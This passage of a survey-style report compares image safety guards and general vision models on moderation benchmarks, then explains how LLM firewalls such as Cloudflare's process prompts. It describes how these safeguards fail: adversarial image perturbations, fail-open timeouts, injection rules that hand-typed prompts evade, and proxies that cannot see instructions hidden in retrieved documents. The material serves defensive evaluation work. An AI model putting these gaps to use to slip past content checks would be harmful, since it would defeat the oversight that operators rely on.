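| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 32.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |

The overall scores are the published ones. They differ somewhat from the averages of the five columns, but both rank the models in the same order.

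All three guards did worse overall than the general-purpose model. Under L1, where the right answer is always "safe", LlavaGuard-7B got half the pictures wrong and QwenGuard-7B got 84% wrong. The general-purpose model did not do well either. Under L5, flagging every picture would give an F1 of about 74, higher than that of any model in the table.

Piao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time. After training on L1, the model scored 100 under L1 and 0 under the other four policies. This is an extreme case because L1 permits everything, so training on it can only teach a model to answer "safe". Training on L5 raised the L5 score from 70.3 to 84.4. The L1 and L2 scores fell by 6.8 and 1.4 points, but the L3 and L4 scores rose slightly.

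The researchers call the declines under L1 and L2 severe, which seems too strong. The benchmark is small (the paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another), so one or two images could account for a 1.4-point change. The poor results of the existing guards are better evidence of overfitting.

### Training a guard to follow the policy it receives

Piao and colleagues also propose a two-stage training method, SafeGuard-VL. The first stage teaches the model to describe unsafe content without judging it. General-purpose models often leave explicit details out of their descriptions, and a guard that misses such details can't compare them with a rule. The researchers collected about 100,000 images and had Qwen2.5-VL caption them. A more permissive model, Gemma 27B, then added the missing details while changing as little of the wording as possible. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL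 on the corrected captions. Because these were close to its own writing, the training was less likely to damage its other abilities.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a policy and writes several answers, and each answer earns a reward if its verdict is correct under that policy. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

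If two of four answers are correct, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Zhu and colleagues use a similar algorithm for GuardReasoner-Omni, and for this stage they keep only the training examples that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

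A version of SafeGuard-VL that skipped the first stage scored 45.6 on SafeEditBench, while QwenGuard, which learned from the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, scored 32.8. In one example, the policy explicitly permitted museum displays of guns. SafeGuard-VL accepted a photograph of a revolver in a museum-like display, but QwenGuard rejected it because firearms were "a violation". QwenGuard also returned a safety report when asked a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching, and a guard that ignores a simple instruction may well ignore a policy too.

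Still, 45.6 is below the 48.7 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored without guard training. Adding edited pairs of images to the training data raised SafeGuard-VL's score to 49.4, but a gain of 0.7 over Qwen2.5-VL-7B is too small to mean much on so few pictures. Reinforcement learning seems to have avoided most of the harm done by ordinary fine-tuning, but there is little evidence here that it made the model better at following new policies.

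### Examples whose labels change with the rules

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) address the problem mainly through the training data. SingGuard is a family of guards from the Chinese company Ant Group, with 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Its default taxonomy covers more than 80 types of risk, but the operator can replace or extend it with rules in the request. The guard returns a verdict and the name of the rule the content violates.

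The team trained SingGuard on about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples that include images. Many samples appear with different sets of rules, and the correct label depends on the rules present. The cannabis advertisement could appear three times in such a dataset:

- With a rule against promoting drugs, it is unsafe.
- With the same rule and an exemption for licensed shops, it is safe.
- With only a rule against weapons, it is safe.

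A model that ignores the rules cannot get all three right. The team also reworded and reordered the rules so that the guard could not rely on familiar titles or positions.

SingGuard has three modes, including a fast mode that gives a verdict immediately and a slow mode that gives a provisional verdict, checks the rules one by one, and then gives a final answer. In slow mode, the reasoning could end up as just a justification for the provisional verdict. To counter this during reinforcement learning, the team rewarded the final answer and excluded the first word, "safe" or "unsafe", from the update.

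Hybrid mode stops after the first word if the guard is confident enough, and otherwise continues with the full reasoning. The guard measures confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen word by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe", much as ShieldGemma 2 does for "Yes" and "No". Fast mode took 0.43 seconds per sample, hybrid mode 0.67 and slow mode 7.28. If full reasoning takes as long in hybrid mode as in slow mode, the guard used it for fewer than one sample in ten.

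The test of changed rules used 2,000 examples, divided equally among the four combinations of old and new labels. SingGuard in slow mode reached an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for the baseline, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Label under the old rules → new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, hybrid | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
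| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 71.95% | 73.83% | 74.15% |

SingGuard improves on the baseline only in the cases where the correct answer is "unsafe", and it does slightly worse in the other two rows. A general tendency to flag more does not fully explain the improvement, because over the whole test slow mode raised the detection rate from 45% to 66% while the false-positive rate rose only from 16% to 18%.

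Fine-tuning had already raised accuracy to 0.7090 before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore improve policy-following, although the SafeGuard-VL experiments might suggest that it always does harm. The effect probably depends on whether the training examples require the model to apply the rules. GuardReasoner-VL, whose training instructions contained no written policy, scored 0.6120 on this test, below the baseline.

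Even in slow mode, SingGuard missed 43% of the violations that a new rule had created and wrongly flagged 28% of the items that a new rule had made acceptable. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general-purpose model that reasons before answering, scored 0.7085 without any guard training, so much of the gain may be available without a specialised guard. The test may also be easier than real use, because AI models wrote its rules and checked that each one clearly applied or did not. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous or conflicting rules can still cause inconsistent verdicts.

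### When rules interact

The policies of large platforms are full of exceptions and conditions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, drew on public policies from companies including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok to build a test with 93 rules and 2,166 cases, each combining an image with text. They labelled 92 relations between rules, of four types. The examples below are invented:

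| Relation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One rule replaces another's result | Drug images are forbidden, except in medical information |
| Gating | A rule applies only if a condition is met | Drug images are forbidden if they encourage use |
| Threshold | One rule makes another stricter or looser | For child audiences, even mild drug references are forbidden |
| Independent | Both rules apply separately | Drug sales are forbidden, and so is nudity |

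Some cases can't be decided from the picture and text alone. If cannabis advertisements are acceptable for adults but not for children, the right decision depends on who will see them. Lu and colleagues test whether a model detects when such information is missing, and then whether it reaches the right outcome for different audiences and purposes. The first three scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The last is the share of cases in which the model got every outcome right.

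| Task | Best model | LlavaGuard-7B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that a case meets | 69.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 55.9 | 91.2 |
| Identify how rules relate | 64.8 (Gemini-3.1) | 4.7 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether information is missing | 64.5 (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 48.7 | 88.9 |
| Reach the right outcome in every context | 35.4 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 13.8 | 84.2 |

LlavaGuard was the best model at recognising when a case met a rule about visible content, with a score of 83.7. It scored only 35.9 on rules about the content's purpose, such as education or raising awareness. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 6.6 at identifying relations, almost as low as LlavaGuard. Lu and colleagues suggest that safety training may weaken a model's understanding of how rules relate to each other. Their evidence is limited because they compare LlavaGuard with Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of LlavaGuard's own base model,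 Llava-OneVision.

In the relation task, models also have to name relations from the policy text, without any image. A guard could fail at this and still apply an exception correctly. The final task is a better guide to moderation because it tests the outcomes themselves. Its scoring is strict because one mistake fails the whole case, and models did better on individual outcomes, where the best macro-F1 was 67.1. But the human experts still scored 84.2 under the same strict scoring.

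Clearer instructions helped only a little. When Lu and colleagues gave the models an explicit list of the rules and their relations, the score for recognising missing information rose by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. Separate conditions had helped GPT-5.4 a lot in *FVH-Bench*, but there they helped it judge what it was shown, whereas here it had to notice that something was missing.

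## How image guards compare with general-purpose vision models

General-purpose models recognise more kinds of harmful image than narrow detectors do. The best guard models score higher than general-purpose models, but mostly in tests that their own developers ran. Part of their lead comes from training on images with the same kind of labels as the test images.

### The UnsafeBench baseline

Most comparisons start from UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues released in 2024 and published as a conference paper in 2025. It contains 10,146 images in 11 categories, about half from the web and half AI-generated. Many of the 6,098 safe images closely resemble unsafe ones, because the researchers found the images by searching for 158 keywords related to harm.

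The researchers tested the five narrow detectors (NudeNet, LAION's detector, MultiHeaded, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion filter) and three general-purpose models: GPT-4V (an early OpenAI model that accepts images) and two smaller open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Each general-purpose model judged every image three times, with differently worded instructions, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They counted a refusal to answer as a verdict of "unsafe".

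GPT-4V had the highest overall F1, 0.709, compared with 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. None of the narrow detectors covers every category. Q16 and NudeNet, two small, free programs often used together, scored 0.665 as a pair on the categories they cover, which is fairly close to GPT-4V.

GPT-4V was also slower and more expensive. It took about 50 minutes to classify 1,000 images, or three seconds per image, whereas NudeNet and similar detectors need only a few hundredths of a second on one graphics card. Those 1,000 images cost about $20, so a site that receives a million pictures a day would have paid $20,000 a day. Prices for current models may be very different.

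The table below shows F1 by category. The second column gives the F1 a guard would get by flagging every image, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe images in each category.

| Category | Flagging everything | Best narrow detector | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.278 | 0.533 (Q16) | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 0.366 | 0.475 (Q16) | 0.681 |
| Violence | 0.594 | 0.648 (Q16) | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.314 | 0.483 (Q16) | 0.590 |
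| Sexual | 0.786 | 0.785 (Stable Diffusion filter) | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.681 | 0.784 (Q16) | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.686 | 0.571 (Q16) | 0.780 |
| Deception | 0.516 | 0.652 (Q16) | 0.673 |
| Political | 0.739 | 0.600 (MultiHeaded) | 0.780 |
| Health | 0.532 | 0.498 (Q16) | 0.492 |
| Spam | 0.568 | None | 0.537 |
| Overall | 0.570 | None | 0.709 |

On sexual images, the imaginary guard does as well as the best narrow detector and much better than NudeNet, which scored 0.624. Overall, it beats LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It scores well because F1 doesn't count harmless images that are correctly passed, and because 65% of the images in the sexual category are unsafe, so false alarms lower its score only a little. A detector that caught half of the unsafe images and almost never raised a false alarm would have a lower F1 than the imaginary guard but would be far more useful.

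GPT-4V scored lowest on hate, and below Q16, because it raised too many false alarms. It caught 86% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones, while Q16 caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%. A platform with enough staff to review the alarms might still prefer GPT-4V. Some of the missed images showed well-known neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols. The paper's count of 58 hateful images missed by both tools can't be right, because GPT-4V missed only about 23 of the 160 in the category. The 58 is more likely the number that at least one of the two missed.

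### Generated images and small changes

GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost the same on web images (0.712) as on generated ones (0.707), but its scores in some categories changed a lot. On deception, which covers conspiracy theories, GPT-4V's F1 fell from 0.827 on web images to 0.422 on generated ones, and Q16's fell from 0.762 to 0.384. Much of the drop may be because half of the web images in this category are unsafe, compared with only 18% of the generated ones. The F1 of a guard that flagged every image would also fall, from 0.667 to 0.302. On political images, where the unsafe share rises from 41% to 76%, both tools scored much higher on the generated images.

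Qu and colleagues also ran a small test that avoids this problem by keeping the pictures' content the same. They altered 17 realistic unsafe photographs to look more like typical generated images and discarded any version whose content had changed. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally recognised fewer of the altered versions as the images looked less like ordinary photographs. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 17 originals, but the test supports the view that detectors trained on photographs do worse on generated art.

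In another test, the researchers deliberately changed images in ways too small for a person to notice and counted how many correct verdicts stayed correct. On web images, the narrow detectors kept 30% to 51% of their correct verdicts, InstructBLIP kept 56% and LLaVA kept 73%. These averages include random noise, which rarely changed a verdict. Excluding noise, NudeNet kept about 7%, the best narrow detectors about 34%, InstructBLIP 42% and LLaVA 65%. The test required access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could not include GPT-4V. The results matter most for free detectors, because anyone can download and study them.

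### How much a guard gains from familiar labels

Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench to create PerspectiveVision, which identifies the category an image violates and lets the operator choose which categories to enforce. On the remaining 20%, it scored 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. The team's small classifiers, trained on CLIP embeddings of the same images, scored higher, at 0.859.

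Most of this lead disappeared on five other datasets. The paper reports average F1 scores of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision, 0.830 for GPT-4V and 0.752 for the small classifiers. Averaging the paper's individual scores for the five datasets instead gives 0.815, 0.789 and 0.703, but the ranking is the same.

Even these averages overstate performance, because three of the five datasets appear to contain only unsafe images, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm on them. On the other two, PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and 0.675, and GPT-4V scored 0.532 and 0.577. Fine-tuning LLaVA to make PerspectiveVision made it much more resistant to small image changes designed to fool it. After such changes, PerspectiveVision still correctly classified 95% of the UnsafeBench images it had originally got right, and 91% of those in a separate set of generated images.

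A guard can therefore score much higher on a benchmark by learning how one team labels images, without becoming much better at judging images in general. This is a reason to be cautious about newer guards that have also trained on UnsafeBench.

### The 2026 comparison

In June 2026, *SingGuard* compared Ant Group's guards with other guards and with general-purpose models on UnsafeBench and five other image tests, which cover pornography, hateful memes, weapons, crime scenes and violence. LLaVAShield is a guard for long conversations that include images, and Llama Guard 4 is Meta's guard for text and images. The last column of the table gives the published average over all six tests, and the column before it gives the average without UnsafeBench.

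| Model | Type | UnsafeBench | Average of the other five | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | Guard | 0.800 | 0.937 | 0.914 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Guard | 0.842 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| LLaVAShield | Guard | 0.609 | 0.873 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 0.543 | 0.865 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 0.721 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| LlavaGuard | Guard | 0.578 | 0.822 | 0.781 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 0.496 | 0.835 | 0.779 |
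| ShieldGemma 2 | Guard | 0.532 | 0.743 | 0.708 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.660 |

SingGuard's developers ran this comparison and chose the tests. They trained SingGuard on UnsafeBench's training images, though not its test images, and on data they collected about pornography, hateful memes, weapons, crime scenes and violence, the same subjects as the other five tests. Much of SingGuard's lead may come from training on similar images. It also scored lower on UnsafeBench (0.800) than Qu and colleagues' small classifiers (0.859), which were trained only on UnsafeBench.

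GuardReasoner-VL led GPT-5.1 by 0.046 on the published average, but only because of UnsafeBench. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on the other five tests. It also had the highest score on hateful memes, 0.878, against 0.850 for SingGuard-4B. Memes often require a model to read the text, recognise who is in the picture and work out what the two imply together, so general knowledge helps. Outside UnsafeBench, SingGuard-4B's lead over GPT-5.1 was largest on violence, where it scored a perfect 1.000 against 0.877. LLaVAShield also scored 1.000, so the violence test cannot distinguish between the best guards.

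ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, the two best-known guards from large companies, both had lower averages than the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 0.715. Specialisation therefore does not guarantee that a guard will beat a general-purpose model, even one of similar size.

### False alarms behind a high F1

*SingGuard* gives more detail about its own benchmark, which has 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 harmless images on sensitive subjects. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

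| Model | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 99% | 34% | 68% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96% | 70% | 15% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 72% | 69% | 12% |
| SafeGuard-VL | 64% | 77% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53% | 69% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% | 86% | 3% |

LLaVAShield had the third-highest average in the six-test comparison, but on this benchmark it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless images. SingGuard-8B caught nearly twice as many unsafe images as Qwen3-VL-8B but raised about five times as many false alarms. If 1% of the pictures on a website were unsafe and these rates held, about 6% of SingGuard-8B's alarms would be correct, compared with 14% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. False-alarm rates should be lower on ordinary pictures, since the harmless images in this benchmark are deliberately borderline.

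The paper's figures for SingGuard-4B on this test match its figures on a multilingual text test to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error. This part of the paper leaves out GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it gives no false-positive rates on images for the strongest general-purpose models.

### Why GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-4V

GPT-5.1 scored 0.543 on UnsafeBench, while the much older GPT-4V scored 0.709. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.840 and 0.878 on the other five tests, so weaker image understanding probably does not explain its lower score. The choice of test images does not explain it either, because GPT-4V scored 0.717 on the fifth of the benchmark that Qu and colleagues held out.

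Instructions probably matter more. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when simply asked to classify each image as safe or unsafe. Adding the definition of each category raised this to 0.68, and also telling the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images raised it to 0.71. Taking a majority vote over three answers added little, since the best single set of instructions did as well. *SingGuard* does not print the instructions used for GPT-5.1, but it describes one shared interface for all models and prints SingGuard's default policy.

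That policy differs from the one behind UnsafeBench's labels, an early content policy for OpenAI's DALL·E image generator. OpenAI's rules limited what a new product should draw, and they covered politicians, ballot boxes, protests, the treatment of disease and spam. Few people would call a photograph of a vaccination harmful. SingGuard's default policy has no category for health or spam, and its political category covers rumours, unrest and attacks on public figures. A model that applied SingGuard's policy correctly would pass the vaccination photograph, and UnsafeBench would count that as a mistake.

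By a rough calculation, missing political, health and spam images could account for about two thirds of the F1 difference between GPT-4V and GPT-5.1. These three categories make up 27% of the unsafe images in UnsafeBench. If a judge with a precision and a detection rate of 0.709 each began to miss all of them while its precision stayed the same, its detection rate would fall to 0.52 and its F1 would fall from 0.709 to 0.60.

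The scoring rules also differed. Qu and colleagues counted a refusal as "unsafe", so a model that refused to discuss an explicit picture was marked correct. *SingGuard* counts any reply without a clear verdict as wrong. This may have lowered GPT-5.1's scores, but probably not by much, since its 0.863 on pornography would be hard to reach if it often refused.

The policy explanation is still an inference, and it does not fit Qwen3-VL-235B's result well. That model scored 0.721 on UnsafeBench through the same interface, so whatever lowered GPT-5.1's score did not affect every general-purpose model equally. Qwen3-VL-235B may have flagged doubtful images more readily than GPT-5.1.

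Scores for the same guard also vary between teams. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.532 on UnsafeBench in SingGuard's comparison but 0.473 in one by Piao and colleagues, who reported nine of the 11 categories. A difference of 0.05 between guards scored in separate papers therefore means very little.

### Moderation services against human labels

Many companies use a hosted moderation service instead of running a guard themselves. In October 2026, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, and ShieldGemma 2 on 1,500 AI-generated images in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. At least four of the eight raters judged each image for five kinds of harm. They agreed closely on sexual content, violence and self-harm (kappas between 0.80 and 0.85), but less on hate (0.61) and stereotypes (0.62).

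The researchers counted an image as flagged if a tool's score was above 0.5. Each cell gives precision, detection rate and AUC, in that order.

| Type of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.2%, 30.4%, 0.92 | 64.7%, 70.7%, 0.83 | 10.0%, 20.1%, 0.50 |
| Violence | 93.4%, 68.6%, 0.94 | 93.7%, 63.4%, 0.81 | 59.3%, 37.2%, 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 93.3%, 14.9%, 0.95 | 17.5%, 64.9%, 0.71 | 9.4%, 58.5%, 0.68 |
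| Hate | 3.5%, 4.3%, 0.49 | 100%, 6.8%, 0.53 | 22.4%, 56.0%, 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2%, 8.2%, 0.47 | 0%, 0%, 0.49 | 9.9%, 31.7%, 0.46 |

Some of these failures are at tasks the tool doesn't claim to do. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma 2 have no category for hate or stereotypes. For these harms, the researchers used the highest score in any category, so a hateful image could count as detected because the tool scored it as violent. The results show that an operator cannot rely on OpenAI's service to catch hateful images, but they are weak evidence of how well its existing categories work. Rekognition's flags on hateful images were all correct, but there were only about 16 of them.

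ShieldGemma 2 had an AUC of 0.50 on sexual images, which is no better than chance, although Google trained it on a policy for this kind of content. The way the researchers ran the guard may partly explain the result.

### What the threshold hides

On sexual images, OpenAI's service had a precision of 98.2% and an AUC of 0.92 but caught only 30.4% of the images the raters considered unsafe. It flagged about 56 images, all but one correctly, and missed about 126. The high AUC shows that the service could tell sexual images from harmless ones fairly well, but it gave many of the sexual images scores below 0.5.

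The gap between AUC and detection rate was even wider for self-harm, with an AUC of 0.95 and a detection rate of 14.9%. An operator could catch more unsafe images by lowering the threshold. The right threshold depends on the operator's own images, and a score of 0.5 has no special meaning unless someone has checked that half of the images with that score are unsafe.

Lowering Rekognition's threshold would probably not help. The AUC of a tool that outputs only yes or no is the average of its detection rate and the share of harmless images it passes. For Rekognition on sexual images, these are 71% and about 95%, which average to 0.83, the same as its measured AUC. The scores the researchers collected therefore seem to contain no useful information below 0.5, perhaps because the service omits low-confidence labels. The same calculation for OpenAI's service gives 0.65, well below its measured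 AUC of 0.92, so its lower scores contain a lot of information.

Some of the missed images were also borderline. The main results count an image as unsafe even if the raters found the harm only mild. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted mild images as safe, OpenAI's detection rate for sexual images rose to 44.4% with a precision of 96.5%, so nearly half of the sexual images it had missed were mild. Its detection rate for violence rose from 68.6% to 78.3%.

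The researchers suspect that these tools do worse on AI-generated images because their developers trained them mostly on photographs. The UnsafeBench results make this plausible, but the researchers did not test the tools on a matching set of photographs, so their study cannot confirm it.

Thresholds can also bias a comparison between guards. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) converts a continuous risk score into a verdict using a different threshold for each benchmark, while most of the competing guards keep their own built-in decision rule. A guard with a threshold suited to each test has an advantage that it may lose in a real product, where the operator must choose a threshold before knowing what users will upload.

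### Several images at once and newer models

General-purpose models can process several images together, a practical advantage over many moderation services. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests this ability with images that are harmless separately but harmful in combination. It covers moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, along with Llama Guard 4 and general-purpose models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four services take one image at a time, so the researchers had to join the pictures into a composite. This may put the services at a further disadvantage, since Qu and colleagues found that narrow detectors often misjudged pictures made up of smaller ones.

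All of these comparisons used general-purpose models that predate the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 generations. A guard that beat GPT-5.1 may therefore have a smaller lead, or none, over the models an operator could use as a judge today.

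## How an LLM firewall processes a request

An LLM firewall runs several checks on the same text, combines their results and acts on them, usually while the user waits. How well it protects a model depends on how accurate the checks are, which text reaches them, and what happens when one of them doesn't finish.

### One prompt through Cloudflare's firewall

Cloudflare works as a reverse proxy for other companies' websites, which means it receives each visitor's request first and then passes it on to the website's own server. It is therefore well placed to inspect prompts before they reach that server. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps, 2025) explains how Cloudflare's product did this.

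Take a customer who tells a shop's support chatbot that she has paid twice for the same order, and who types in her full credit card number. Her request goes through five steps:

1. Cloudflare's proxy receives the request and finds that its address belongs to an AI application.
2. A small program on Cloudflare's network sends the prompt to two detectors at the same time. One looks for personal data. The other is Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, which looks for 13 kinds of unsafe content.
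3. The firewall writes the results into named fields. The field for personal data is now "true", with the category "credit card", and the field for unsafe topics is "false".
4. The operator's rules use these fields. The shop might block any prompt that contains a card number, and log any prompt in the hate category without blocking it.
5. If no rule blocks the prompt, Cloudflare forwards it to the shop's server, which gives it to the model.

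In this case the card rule applies, and the model never receives the number. Another shop could get the same detector results and let the prompt through, because the detectors only supply information for the rules.

The firewall scans only addresses labelled as AI applications, so it does not protect an AI application whose address lacks the label. Finding the addresses to label is difficult. Cloudflare (2025) searched its logs for the web path that major AI providers use for chat, but found only a few matches. It then looked for slow responses, because language models write slowly. About 80% of known AI applications sent data at less than 4 kilobytes per second. But 3% of all server responses were that slow, including those from invoice generators and automatic health checks, and Cloudflare thought it unlikely that so many came from language models. After it excluded the known false matches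 and the addresses whose responses hardly varied in size, about 30,000 addresses remained.

### What happens when a check is slow

The delay a firewall adds is the sum of its checks' times if they run one after another, or the time of the slowest check if they run in parallel. The times below, in milliseconds, are invented, although 500 is close to the figure Cloudflare gives for Llama Guard 3 in a related product.

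| Situation | Personal data | Prompt injection | Unsafe topics | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 50 | 100 | 500 | 650 | 500 |
| Guard model overloaded | 50 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,150 | 3,000 |

A fourth check that took 100 milliseconds would raise the sequential total to 750 milliseconds in normal traffic but leave the parallel total at 500. The disadvantage of parallel checks is that they all run on every prompt. A sequential firewall that checked for personal data first could block the shop customer's prompt after 50 milliseconds, without running the compute-intensive guard model.

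Radwan and Deschamps write that delay does not increase as Cloudflare adds detectors. This is a little too strong, because any detector is occasionally slow. If each of three detectors independently takes more than a second on 1% of prompts, about 3% of prompts wait more than a second. With ten such detectors, nearly 10% do.

Cloudflare limited the delay by giving each analysis two seconds. When the time ran out, the firewall used whatever results it already had. In the second row of the table, it would stop waiting after 2,000 milliseconds with results for personal data and prompt injection but none for unsafe topics. Without that result, a rule that blocks unsafe topics would presumably let the prompt through. Security engineers call this failing open. It keeps the chatbot running, but the operator loses a check when the system is under strain. The two-second limit dates from 2025, and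 Cloudflare may have changed it.

The alternative is to fail closed, which means blocking a prompt whenever a check does not finish. An overloaded detector can then make the whole chatbot unavailable. In AI Gateway, a separate Cloudflare product that handles traffic between an application and its model provider, the operator's settings determine whether a request is blocked or let through. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if the guard model does not respond, the gateway blocks the request when the operator has set at least one category of harm to "block". If the operator has only set categories to "flag", the request proceeds unchecked.

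IBM's firewall, OneShield, waits for every detector because its policy manager needs all the results together, as DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *OneShield*. For example, an operator may want to allow people's names and slightly rude language, but block a text that contains both a name and any hatred. No single detector can apply that rule. Cloudflare's rules can also combine fields, so a timeout in one detector could disable a combined rule even if the other had finished.

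Waiting for the detectors adds little delay only if the slowest one is fast. DeLuca and colleagues report that their slowest detector takes an average of 0.521 milliseconds on prompts of up to 150 tokens (words or parts of words). That is hard to believe, because several of the supposedly faster detectors are neural networks that can run on ordinary processors. The intended unit may be seconds.

### What Cloudflare has added since 2025

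The product is now called AI Security for Apps. Cloudflare announced in March 2026 that the product had left its test phase (*AI Security for Apps is now generally available*). According to Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Security for Apps*, updated in August 2026, any customer can use the part that finds AI applications, but the detectors are a paid extra for enterprise customers.

The main addition is a check for prompt injection. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a score from 1 to 99, in which low numbers mean a likely attack. A prompt that scores 35 passes if the operator blocks scores below 30, but is blocked if the threshold is 50. The documentation calls a threshold of 50 "strict" because it blocks more. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* describes a second score that runs in the same direction, but calls a threshold of 20 "strict" and 50 "permissive".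 Because the labels are inconsistent, the number is a better guide for operators than the label.

Rules can combine the injection score with information about the visitor. One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks a prompt only if it looks like an injection and also seems to come from an automated program. This should reduce false alarms, but the same prompt gets through if a person types it by hand.

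The firewall must also find the prompt inside the request. Requests usually arrive in JSON, a common format for structured data, but AI providers put the prompt in different places. Cloudflare's firewall supports the layouts the main providers use. If it doesn't recognise the layout, it scans the entire request, which Cloudflare warns can cause false alarms. For example, if the shop's software sends the customer's name with every message, the name could set off the personal-data detector even if the model never receives it. The firewall doesn't scan requests that aren't in JSON.

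### Checking the response

Radwan and Deschamps described checks on the model's responses as a major part of Cloudflare's plans, but a year later the product still examines only prompts. All eight fields in Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* describe the prompt, and *Log mode versus production mode* directs operators to AI Gateway if they need to see responses. However, Cloudflare's general web firewall has an older feature that looks for card numbers and secret keys in server responses. Molteni recommended it for language models in 2024 in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*.

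A firewall that scans only prompts can't catch a harmful response to an innocent one. For example, the shop's chatbot might reveal one customer's address while answering another's ordinary question. Other vendors have also been slow to add response scanning. F5's *July 28, 2026* (2026), the release notes for a competing firewall, announced the feature and recommended using it only where necessary, because responses are often much longer than prompts and so take more time and computation to scan. F5 also told customers to test the feature first, since its performance data covered only prompts.

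Streaming makes the problem worse because most chatbots show an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and a card number can be split between two pieces. Depending on how the application connects to it, AI Gateway either checks the streamed answer and logs the result while the user still receives everything, or holds back the whole answer until it has checked it, which removes the streaming. If the response contains the web address of a generated image, the gateway checks the address and not the image, so an operator who wants to stop unsafe pictures also needs an image guard.

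In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company Neural Trust, propose a compromise. Their firewall would check text as it streams, mask forbidden text such as a phone number, and cut off the answer if necessary, though the user may already have read the beginning of a harmful answer. They also propose a standard measure of delay, which compares response times with and without the firewall at the 95th percentile (the time that 95% of requests stay within). But timing stops when the model starts to write, so the measure would miss any delay from checking the response.

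### Proxies, cloud services and libraries

Suppose the shop's chatbot can look up documents, such as the refund policy, and issue refunds through a tool. A firewall can inspect different parts of this process, depending largely on where it runs.

| Form | Examples | Retrieved documents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in front of the application | Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps | No | No |
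| Gateway between application and model | Cloudflare's AI Gateway | Yes, as part of the prompt | Only as text passing to and from the model |
| Cloud service | Azure Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google Model Armor | If the application sends them | If the application sends them |
| Library | NeMo Guardrails, LLM Guard, LlamaFirewall | If the developer passes them in | Yes, before they run, if the developer adds the check |

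A proxy in front of the application receives the customer's message before the shop's server adds anything to it. The server retrieves the refund policy later, so the proxy cannot detect instructions hidden in it. However, a proxy does not require the shop to change its software, and a company with dozens of chatbots can apply one firewall policy to all of them. A gateway is more likely to catch hidden instructions because it receives the complete prompt, including the documents.

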